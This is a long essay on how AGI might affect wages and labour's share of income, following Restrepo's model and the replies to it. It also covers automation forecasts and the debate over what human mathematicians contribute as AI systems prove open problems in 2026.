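How far the wage ceiling falls depends on the price of compute. In Restrepo's model, that price falls as compute accumulates and then levels off, because extra compute always has some productive use. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch described Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. Patel pointed out a recent exception, the H100, a chip widely used for AI. It costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips now exist, because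 smarter models have made computing time more valuable. If this continued, it would keep the wage ceiling higher, at least until software needed less compute for the same work.

### Labour's share of income

In the limiting case, owners of compute receive *A* × *Q* and workers receive *A* times their total compute equivalent. Labour's share of income is then at most

Σ CEU(*s*)*H*(*s*) / (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*)*H*(*s*))

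Restrepo illustrates the scale with estimates of the human brain's computing power, which range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the top of that range, 8 billion people have a combined computing power of 8 × 10²⁷. If total machine compute is 10²⁸, labour's share of income, about 60 per cent today, would be at most about 44 per cent. If machine compute is 10³⁰, the share would be at most 0.8 per cent.

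| Total machine compute (operations per second) | Labour's maximum share at 10¹⁸ per person | Labour's maximum share at 10¹⁵ per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 99.9% | 44% |
| 10²⁸ | 44% | 0.08% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 0.0008% |

The timing depends heavily on the brain figure, which is very uncertain. Compute grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and the mid-2020s. At that pace, it would take roughly 40 years to go from 10²¹ to 10²⁸, but about 25 to reach 10²⁵, where the lower brain figure gives the same 44 per cent. Brain power may also be the wrong measure. A cheap calculator does the sums that once occupied de Prony's clerks with a tiny fraction of the computing in one clerk's head. The relevant measure is the compute needed to do the job, which nobody knows for most jobs. The share still tends to zero as long as compute keeps growing and the compute needed to replace a person does not grow.

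Labour's share of income can fall to near zero without making workers poor. In a 2022 model by Ray and Mookherjee, automation can drive that share to zero while real wages rise without limit. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) contrasts this with its own model, in which the number of jobs that people fill shrinks along with labour income. The few who still have jobs may do well, but average pay across the whole workforce can go to zero.

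Wages have a fixed ceiling in Restrepo's basic model, but they can keep rising in an extension where computers also do science. Better technology raises the output of each unit of compute, and so the value of human work that saves compute. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year, and technology grows half as fast because ideas get harder to find, output grows by about 30 per cent a year and production workers' wages by about 10 per cent. Their pay would double roughly every seven years while their share of income fell towards zero. The person in the example would still earn a twentieth of a computer-hour, the value of which would keep rising.

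### Higher average wages and work not worth automating

Restrepo finds that, even without better technology, wages as a whole end up at least as high as they were before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and working as people used to. They would produce goods worth their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so the move cannot raise total output, and their current wages must be at least as high as their old ones. This holds for workers as a group, so workers in some occupations may still lose badly.

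The proof assumes that people in the zone keep everything they had before. Benzell objects that a powerful AI might use up the forest's wood before people could cut any. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if people must compete with the machines for other scarce resources, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of inputs such as land and energy. Restrepo adds that wages and rents together would still rise. That is correct within the model, but people who own no land might not share in the gain.

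Before discussing the paper, Benzell gave a 70 per cent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today, and raised it to 71 per cent afterwards. Benzell thought a large fall in labour's share was more than 90 per cent likely, but gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the share would drop below 1 per cent within that century. Fradkin doubted that one can infer much about the next hundred years from a result about the infinitely distant future.

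Some people may also keep much the same jobs. Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may be supplementary, and that compute may instead go to problems such as fusion or defence against asteroids. In the extension with science, an economy whose knowledge lags behind its computing power should put extra compute into research early on, which would leave less for automating ordinary jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) describes such jobs as "not worth the trouble" in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*. The wage ceiling would still apply to them, however. If a receptionist's pay rose above the cost of the compute needed to run the front desk, the hotel would automate the job. Restrepo therefore thinks most people's living standards would depend on who owns the compute, and suggests a universal income or treating compute as a public resource.

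### Is some essential work human by nature?

The conference asked three economists, Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian, to respond to the paper. In *Discussion* (2025), they question whether a computer could replace an athlete, since people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. If a job's value comes from a person doing it, no amount of compute will let a machine provide that value.

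Thompson and colleagues answer part of this objection themselves. The economy can grow without limit as long as computers do enough jobs to keep output growing while the rest stays fixed. Sport could remain entirely human without holding back the economy, and most of Restrepo's conclusions would still follow.

Restrepo also replies in the slides that human sport competes with entertainment made by AI, and that even if everyone valued some human art without limit, it would support rising wages for only a few performers. Different cultures admire different things, and Restrepo jokes that Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia.

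Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, thinks stars are the wrong example. In the interview with Patel, Imas points to ordinary jobs such as medicine, where a patient might pay extra for a doctor to explain a diagnosis even if machines did everything else. Imas and colleagues tested this preference by asking people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print. When only one copy existed, people valued a human artist's print much more than one made by AI. With 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, but the price of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks the buyers of the single print were paying for a connection with the artist.

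The experiment is good evidence that some people will pay for human involvement, but it doesn't show that they would spend a growing share of their income on it. Trammell doubts they would. A Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that once people had enough yoghurt, yurts and horses, they would spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented far more things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects, without much confidence, that machines will keep inventing new goods in the same way. Imas agrees that this could happen and says economists lack the data to settle it.

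### Scarce materials and changing tastes

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that doubling people and compute would double output, because rare earth minerals, for instance, might run short. A shortage would slow growth but not necessarily help workers, since the extra income could go to mine owners. The wage ceiling does not depend on constant returns, because an employer has no reason to pay a person 30 dollars for a job that a computer can do equally well for 20.

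Changing tastes are a better reason to doubt that labour's share goes to zero. As people get richer, they spend relatively more on health care, education and entertainment, and may eventually want no more of some other goods. If they also insist on human teachers and nurses, spending could shift towards human work as machine-made goods become plentiful. Thompson and colleagues add that some people work because they enjoy creating or learning, and would not want a machine to take that over. Those people might keep working, but they would not necessarily be paid for it.

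### Would today's workers gain?

Restrepo compares a world with no computers in production to one where computers can do everything. Thompson and colleagues point out that today's workers are already in between, and that moving from partial to full automation could make them worse off. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when automation mostly takes over the most expert part of a job.

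The package of ten lemmas and a dispute shows how this can happen. Without a computer, a person needs ten hours for the lemmas and one for the dispute, so they make one eleventh of a package an hour. With a computer that can prove lemmas but not settle disputes, they can make one package an hour with lemmas to spare. The person is then the scarce part and can claim nearly the whole value of the package. Once the computer can settle disputes as well, the person's hour is worth a third of a package, which is more than three times its value without a computer but only a third of its value under partial automation.

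Restrepo's account of the transition includes such drops. If firms are waiting for better software, they automate each task as soon as they can. People who still have a task that computers cannot do may earn a large premium, but they lose it when computers can do their last such task. If firms are instead limited by computing capacity, they automate the least demanding tasks first, and workers move gradually to others. Total wages rise throughout this slower transition, though wages in a particular occupation may fall for a while.

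Lichtenberg sees signs of the premium in the United States, where construction workers on data-centre projects earn about 32 per cent more than those on other sites. AI companies need their work and cannot yet automate it, which may explain the higher pay, but an ordinary building boom would also raise wages.

Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI systems could become rich enough to control the political process and stop paying workers what they add to output. Restrepo's model assumes competitive markets, so it cannot address this.

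### Will there be enough cheap compute?

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues think this leaves out some of the most important economics. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Gains in the chips used for AI have slowed less, but those chips face the same physical limits. If hardware stops getting more efficient, increasing compute will require proportionally more money, and firms may stop before automation becomes profitable. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already do would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

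The best reply is that better software can reduce the compute a task needs. By Thompson and colleagues' own figures, more efficient algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while more efficient hardware did as much as a 45-fold increase. They expect that algorithms, too, will eventually reach theoretical limits.

Past gains in language models are weak evidence of what automating a warehouse will cost, so the objection still applies to the timing of automation. The timing matters a great deal to people working now, because wages can rise higher while compute is expensive, and a delay of 40 years would cover most of a career.

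### Forecasts of full automation

Forecast dates for full automation have become much earlier in a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a large 2023 survey of experts in which the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to adopt the technology, moved from 2164 to 2116. These figures are now useful mainly as a record of how distant full automation seemed in 2023.

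Earlier in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Patel greatly shortened this forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had come to solve well-defined problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better, because a laboratory can test whether a new training method works without a theory of why. On this view, automated AI research would then produce the other abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already do all white-collar work.

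Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026) on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 per cent. They disagree about how far AI systems could improve their successors with a roughly fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects the gains to build on one another rapidly, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident of that.

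Patel's date is for expert ability and Erdil's is for full automation, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. An AI that matched every expert in 2030 would satisfy much of Restrepo's first premise, but firms would still need enough compute to use it throughout the economy and enough robots for physical work. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but running a port is much harder.

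Economists who accept rapid progress in AI still disagree about how fast it would change the economy. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect capabilities to keep growing explosively, but consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 or 5 per cent as more reasonable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but labour's share of income falls only from 60 to 45 per cent, which is still far from Restrepo's limit.

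People who build AI expect faster change than most workers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. The staff see new models early, but their work is unusually easy for AI to help with.

Employment figures may be slow to show the effects of machines taking over essential work. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on both the individual skills of AI agents and how well they work together. Imas expects the effects to appear in wages before employment, as they would if cheaper compute lowered the most that people could earn while they kept their jobs.

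## The view that people stay because they set the aims and need to understand

In Restrepo's model, computers can do every kind of work, but people's tastes still decide how much bread and how much wine the economy should make. Several mathematicians similarly argue that people will keep a role in mathematics because somebody has to say what the work is for, and because a machine cannot understand a result on a person's behalf.

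People can have reasons to set the aims and to understand the work even when someone or something else is more capable. A couple building a house choose the number of bedrooms even though their architect knows far more about houses, and someone who wants to play the piano still has to practise, however well a machine plays. By contrast, the view that people keep the work that needs judgement depends on comparing abilities, so a better or cheaper machine could undermine it. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Koberda (2026) accepts that the argument does not require judgement, or even intellectual agency, to remain uniquely human.

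### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave the best-known statement of the aim. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He objected to asking how they prove theorems, because that question assumes that progress consists of proving them.

One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that no neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer, which checked far more cases than anyone could read through. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they mostly believed it but also wanted to understand why the theorem was true.

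Thurston also offered a deliberately circular definition, in which mathematics includes the whole numbers, geometry and whatever else mathematicians study, and mathematicians are "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". On this definition a machine cannot be a mathematician, however many theorems it proves, but that doesn't show that anyone needs mathematicians.

Mathematicians' use of proofs is better evidence. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls a thought experiment from a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav, in which a computer called PYTHIAGORA instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. These answers wouldn't give mathematicians everything they want from proofs. Mathematicians already look for new proofs of theorems they know to be true, because a second proof may bring a technique that works elsewhere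 or connect two fields. Enayat points out that PYTHIAGORA now seems modest, since AI systems can supply the proofs and techniques too.

In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines a machine that proves theorems, explains them beautifully, identifies which questions people find interesting and poses deeper ones of its own. Litt thinks mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine "would not, in itself, produce human understanding of those answers". As Litt says, this depends on people valuing that understanding. Litt also advises universities against rewarding whatever AI still does badly, such as building theories, because the models improve faster than universities adapt.

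Thurston's aim of human understanding has never been universal among mathematicians. Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, replied that Thurston was describing the kind of understanding a teacher wants to give students, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from personal experience. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, compared his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers in their work, and found that these mathematicians saw the subject very differently. Many mathematicians want human understanding from mathematics, but others may reasonably want something else.

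### Braverman on who decides what matters

Mark Braverman of Princeton thinks that settling such disagreements is part of a mathematician's job. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post of 4 December on Scott Aaronson's blog, Braverman (2026) observes that mathematicians could once judge most results by whether they helped with a well-known goal or solved a notoriously hard problem. Now that machines can produce hard proofs on demand, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians can no longer use difficulty to judge importance. They have to argue about whether they want insight, sport, joy, education or useful applications.

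All true theorems are equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so Braverman argues that if some matter more than others, it must be because people value them more. AI can help people explore the options, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Braverman regards people as the point of reference rather than as competitors in a race against machines. Mathematicians may therefore change what they reward without cheating. Braverman writes that if someone invented alchemy, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts when gold lost its value the same day.

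This is convincing as an argument about authority. Even if a program predicted perfectly which theorems people would value, its predictions would be right only because people valued those theorems.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. Guo would subtract from a paper everything that standard AI tools can reproduce and give credit for what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. Under this rule, credit would shrink whenever the tools improved, so mathematicians would be in the race that Braverman wants them to leave. Only the credit for taking responsibility would not shrink, because improving a tool does not make it answerable for a paper.

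### Four functions and four dimensions

*Mathematics of the Future*, by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT (2026), lists four functions that mathematics serves for the rest of society: discovering fundamental truths about the universe, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's intellects. Etingof and Gerovitch call the cultural function "irreducibly human" because a culture needs people to interpret it and pass it on, even if machines make most of the discoveries. For discovery, they first argue that people will be needed to formulate and rank the questions. They then concede that AI may eventually do this better too, and rely instead on Thurston's point that the purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding.

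Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, distinguish four dimensions of mathematical work that are easy to confuse. Knowledge is the results available to mathematicians and the arguments for them. Understanding is grasping how the ideas depend on one another clearly enough to question them.

Making sense is slower and larger in scale. It means fitting new results into the rest of mathematics, which may have to change to make room for them. When Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered a geometry that broke one of Euclid's rules, mathematicians had to revise their idea of what geometry was. Figuring out means finding the language and concepts people need to investigate something that was previously unclear. Hadari and Koberda's example is a seventeen-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which began a research programme that has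 since filled thousands of pages.

Hadari and Koberda think AI has so far shown more promise in producing knowledge than in the other three dimensions. After OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October 2026, one criticism was that they contained few conjectures. But Hadari and Koberda decline to base an argument on this gap. They see no reason in principle why machines could not take over all four dimensions, and note that chatbots already explain some papers better than the people who wrote them.

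### Stewardship across generations

Hadari and Koberda consider an extreme future in which people can never understand the frontier of mathematics, even with a superintelligent AI to explain it, and ask why anyone should then keep human mathematics going. A common answer is that people ought to govern their own beliefs, but Hadari and Koberda point out that this only raises the question of why governing one's own beliefs matters.

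They give several reasons of their own. Education teaches people to judge and criticise for themselves. Communities need shared ways of discussing what they know, and they benefit their members regardless of what they produce. A community that relies entirely on systems it can't question or replace has lost some of its freedom, even if the systems are very reliable.

The reason they find strongest is a duty to future generations. It rests on three moral premises: human flourishing is an end in itself, intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, and people alive now owe future people the conditions to develop their abilities. Mathematical ability is passed on through something like an apprenticeship. If one generation lets the apprenticeship lapse, the next may have no one to learn from, and nobody can assume that AI would restore the lost ability. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*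 (2019) quotes a passage in which Thurston also wrote that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding.

Anyone who accepts the premises has a good reason to keep some people learning advanced mathematics. The argument doesn't establish how many, and it applies equally to music or carpentry. It also supports continuing to practise mathematics rather than preserving it as a profession. Hadari and Koberda themselves say that stewardship does not require keeping today's journals, departments or rewards.

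### Cost, resilience and fairness in a supply chain

Only the part of this view about setting aims applies well to supply chains, since hardly anyone thinks supply chains exist to advance human understanding. An example with invented numbers shows how that part applies.

Suppose the bicycle maker buys all its gears from one factory, and splitting the order between two would cost 100,000 dollars more a year. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the single factory will close for long enough to cost the company 1.6 million dollars, whereas with two factories one could cover for the other. The average loss from relying on one factory is 80,000 dollars a year, so the single factory is cheaper by 20,000. A computer may estimate all these figures better than any manager, but the company would still have to choose whose attitude to risk to adopt. A family with all its savings in the company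 might gladly pay 20,000 dollars a year to avoid ruin, while an investor with shares in 500 companies would not.

Fairness to suppliers raises a similar problem. If the company pays for its gears after 90 days instead of 30, it saves about 26,000 dollars a year in interest at 8 per cent. The supplier, a small business that borrows at 15 per cent, loses about 49,000. A program that only minimised the company's costs under these terms would pay late. A more sophisticated program might offer to pay early in return for a discount of 35,000 dollars. Compared with paying late, this would leave the company 9,000 better off and the supplier 14,000. Someone still has to decide whether that is a fair split, or whether the company should pay early and ask for nothing.

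### Who answers for a failure

If the factory burns down and the shops have no bicycles to sell, customers and shareholders will want somebody to explain the decision, put things right and bear some of the loss. A computer may be able to explain and repair the plan, but it has no savings, licence or career to lose, so punishing it would compensate nobody. A company therefore has a reason to keep a responsible person even if the computer plans better, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect law and professional norms to preserve human work.

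Mathematicians have a strong norm of this kind. *Mathematicians need to act* describes a mathematician who argued for an hour, then admitted the mistake as soon as someone produced a valid argument. But a person can take responsibility for something without understanding it. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the mathematician who released the machine-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis admits not fully understanding it.

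How much work accountability creates depends on what the responsible person has to do. Suppose the bicycle maker's software proposes 2,000 orders a day. One planner could approve them all in eight hours by spending about 14 seconds on each, which is too little time to catch many mistakes. If a regulator required ten minutes per order, the company would need about 42 planners, even with the same software and equally skilled planners. Accountability can therefore protect many jobs, but only if lawmakers or customers insist on a real review and somebody is willing to pay for it.

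### Does setting aims need many people?

Setting aims may employ very few people. A handful of directors can decide once a year how much risk a company will take, and software can apply that decision to every order. Mathematics could also come to employ few people. In a blog post that *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) summarises, the mathematician Timothy Gowers imagines future mathematicians as curators who "make a selection from a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write books about it. He fears that the community of human experts could disappear.

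Braverman replies that a community can credibly judge what matters only if plenty of its members are actively doing mathematics. Braverman also argues that a society in which machines do most of the thinking needs numerate people throughout industry, government and daily life, so that not everyone defers blindly to what the machines produce, and compares this to defence in depth.

Both replies are plausible. Someone who has never struggled with a proof is poorly placed to judge which proofs are interesting, and a public that can't follow a calculation can hardly object to it. But we can't tell from either reply how many professionals are enough. Students, amateurs and engineers could supply much of what Braverman wants.

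### A productive role or a claim to ownership?

Shareholders also set a company's aims, and they receive its profits because they own it, whether or not they work for it. If people's role is to decide what the machines should do, it may look more like shareholding than a job. This would fit Restrepo's conclusion that living standards would come to depend on who owns the compute. Mathematicians as a group own neither the computers nor the public money that pays their salaries.

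It matters whom Braverman means by "us", because even if only people can decide what matters to people, it doesn't follow that mathematicians should decide for everyone else. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford makes the related argument that mathematics should aim to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. Juhász imagines a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that the real point of travel was the scenery. Juhász also argues that nobody would accept cancer researchers turning down a cure from AI because they valued running experiments.

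Juhász is criticizing people who want to ban AI from certain problems, which Braverman and Litt do not propose, but the objection also applies to anyone who expects the public to pay for mathematicians' enjoyment. Braverman's best answer is that years of doing mathematics have given mathematicians the judgement that this next stage requires. That is a good reason to consult them, but it depends on their ability, and Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may become better at choosing questions. If it does, the public would still have the right to set the aims, but mathematicians might lose their special place in setting them.

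### Would anyone pay for understanding?

People usually pay to understand things, as students do, and are rarely paid for it. Someone can therefore make a career of understanding mathematics only if other people benefit from that understanding.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* suggests one practical benefit of understanding. It uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between having a certified proof and knowing why it works, and argues that an idea nobody understands cannot help with the next problem, because only minds can carry a method from one problem to another. But the argument holds only until machines can do this themselves.

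Mathematicians' own record is not encouraging either. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a profession in which "definitions are worth zero points, expository work counts negative", and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Bessis, who has left academic research, once announced a new theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write up the proof. Bessis later realised that the announcement had removed the incentive to do so, because nobody else could now claim the result. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) argues that mathematicians blame AI companies for a conflict between the values mathematicians profess and the incentives they themselves set up. Enayat suspects that market forces will eventually absorb pure mathematics.

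Mathematicians can change the incentives they created. Gowers proposes giving more credit to people who explain machine results and connect them to the rest of mathematics than to people who generate them. Etingof and Gerovitch add that society has long funded pure mathematics for the knowledge itself, and that some posts are funded by endowments that universities generally can't spend on anything else. They also expect teaching to last, since students still attend lectures even though excellent texts have been online for years.

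Braverman separates two complaints behind the claim that research mathematics is finished, one about resources and the other about prestige. On resources, Braverman replies that academic research mathematics in the United States employs only about 8,000 people, roughly twice the number of general and operations managers in paper wholesaling. Outsiders rarely complain about the expense, though mathematicians worry about it. The comparison shows that the public could easily afford to keep the profession, but not that it should. The argument doesn't extend to supply-chain planners, because their employers have good reason to watch salary costs.

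The complaint about prestige is presumably that mathematicians earned their standing by doing what nobody else could. A possible reply draws on Braverman's argument about goalposts. If people assign value to mathematics, mathematicians can choose to admire insight or good teaching instead of being first to a proof. But they have less control over whether students, universities and governments go on admiring them than over what they honour among themselves.

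### Where the three views part

Simon, Langlois and Narayanan expect delegation to slow down where machines are unreliable or cost more than they save. Restrepo expects it to reach all the work that growth depends on. Litt, Hadari and Koberda could accept even Restrepo's prediction, as long as people keep choosing and learning.

The views also differ on what happens when a person corrects a computer. If people have better judgement in unusual cases, a planner who changes the computer's order in such a case should improve the result on average. In Restrepo's limiting case, a computer could make the same correction, given enough compute. If the planner's role is to set the aims, a change that raises costs may still be right, because the company may care about something the program left out. To test this fairly, the planner would have to say what the program left out before seeing the result.

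Narayanan and Kapoor expect the steps around automated work to stay valuable, but Restrepo's wage ceiling would limit pay for those steps too. A right to set aims doesn't guarantee a wage, and what people receive for it depends on what they own, what the law requires and what the public is willing to fund.

The remaining disagreement is about judgement. A company could teach a program to value outcomes and handle exceptions, and lose nothing if the program did both well. It could also let the program choose the company's aims, but then people would no longer set them. People could also keep the formal right to choose but gradually lose the ability to use it, if nobody in the company had planned a supply chain for twenty years.

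## Theorem proving: what was handed over and what people still did

People handed more of the work of theorem proving to machines in 2026 than in the seventy years before. They have divided this work with machines in several ways since the 1950s. It can be separated into five steps: choosing a problem, finding an idea, writing it out as a proof, checking the proof and explaining it to other mathematicians.

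### Machine proof before 2026

Simon and Newell's optimism in 1957 came from the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw the year before. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Whitehead and Russell had already chosen and proved these theorems, and anyone could check the program's proofs by hand.

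In Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, people still devised the strategy, but the computer did a different step. Appel and Haken drew up a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and argued that every map contains at least one of them. They then used the computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no such map exists.

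The proof of the Robbins conjecture came closer to a machine discovery. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to produce all the rules of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved that they are, after searching for about eight days. The proof was short enough for people to check. But McCune had chosen the problem, and the mathematician Steve Winker had already reduced it to a simpler question that suited a search.

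The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations, and the referees could not check all of it. Hales wanted to convince the world that the proof was correct (Computational Complexity, 2026), and led a team that rewrote it for proof assistants. They finished in 2014.

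Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct. Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, which volunteers had to keep repairing because new versions of Lean broke old proofs. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, turned to Lean because he had lingering doubts about one of his proofs. Slides from the Lean (2026) project describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. So even before AI wrote any proofs this difficult, mathematicians could be certain of a proof they did not fully understand.

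### Klowden and Tao's judgement of March 2026

At the start of 2026, most mathematicians could still regard AI as an assistant. In January, The Decoder reported an estimate by Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, that AI tools could solve only one or two per cent of open problems with minimal human help. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, wrote that resolving deep conjectures was "still currently out of reach of a completely autonomous AI", but they thought it very plausible that AI would soon greatly help mathematicians working on them.

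Klowden and Tao had good reasons at the time. Experienced mathematicians often judge an argument by its "smell" before checking it line by line, because people who make serious mistakes usually make visible ones too. AI systems write fluent proofs that pass this test but may still contain an error such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. A proof assistant such as Lean would catch the error, but translating a proof into Lean took five to ten times as long as writing the original.

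Two months later, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described this as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. People chose the problem, which came from a collection of Paul Erdős's problems that OpenAI was using to test the model. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

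*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports similar results from a controlled test the same spring, the second round of First Proof. Mathematicians contribute problems to this project that they have solved but never posted online, so that a model cannot look up the answers. Expert referees marked the solutions of four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. OpenAI then published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which all the advances are on long-standing open problems.

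By October the March judgement was clearly out of date. It was hardly a failed prediction, because Klowden and Tao had written "currently" and warned that new advances might overtake what they said. But anyone planning a career around what AI could not do in March would have had about two months to adjust.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. Ninety of the proofs settled problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

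The best-known result concerns the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes where the primes fall, and especially the points where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis states that they all lie on the centre line, at ½. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from more than a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond ⅞.

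The position of the Riemann zeta function's zeros limits how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. For primes below 10⁸⁰, an upper limit of ⅞ on the zeros' real parts allows an error of roughly 10⁷⁰, while the full Riemann hypothesis allows roughly 10⁴⁰. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for the weaker result.

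People's clearest contribution was the problems, which mathematicians had formulated, some more than a century earlier. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 of them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the published results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The ⅞ result did not come from this standard procedure, so it may have taken far more computing or more human guidance.

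The model also drew on people's earlier ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometrical object with another from a different field. Sauer found the trick, and two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues note that the ⅞ paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. These examples are evidence that the mathematicians who invented the methods mattered, but much weaker evidence that the model needed a mathematician working with it in October.

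OpenAI published the papers without waiting for people to check them. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing results before people had verified or even understood all of them, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, supported this, arguing that people waste their time if they keep working on a theorem that a machine has already proved. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

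It is hard to establish how much OpenAI's staff contributed to most of the proofs, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. Tao had complained in August that companies announce successes but often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used and the human help involved. This time OpenAI did report the number of attempts and the average computing used.

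It can be just as hard to tell who did what in a paper with a human author. Hadari and Koberda report that in late September a journal asked one of them for a quick opinion on a paper. Its author disclosed using AI, but the reviewer could not tell whether the author had developed an idea with the AI's help or had merely asked it for a paper. As such disclosures become more common, published papers will become a poor record of what people contributed.

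### Local smoothing and the experts who came afterwards

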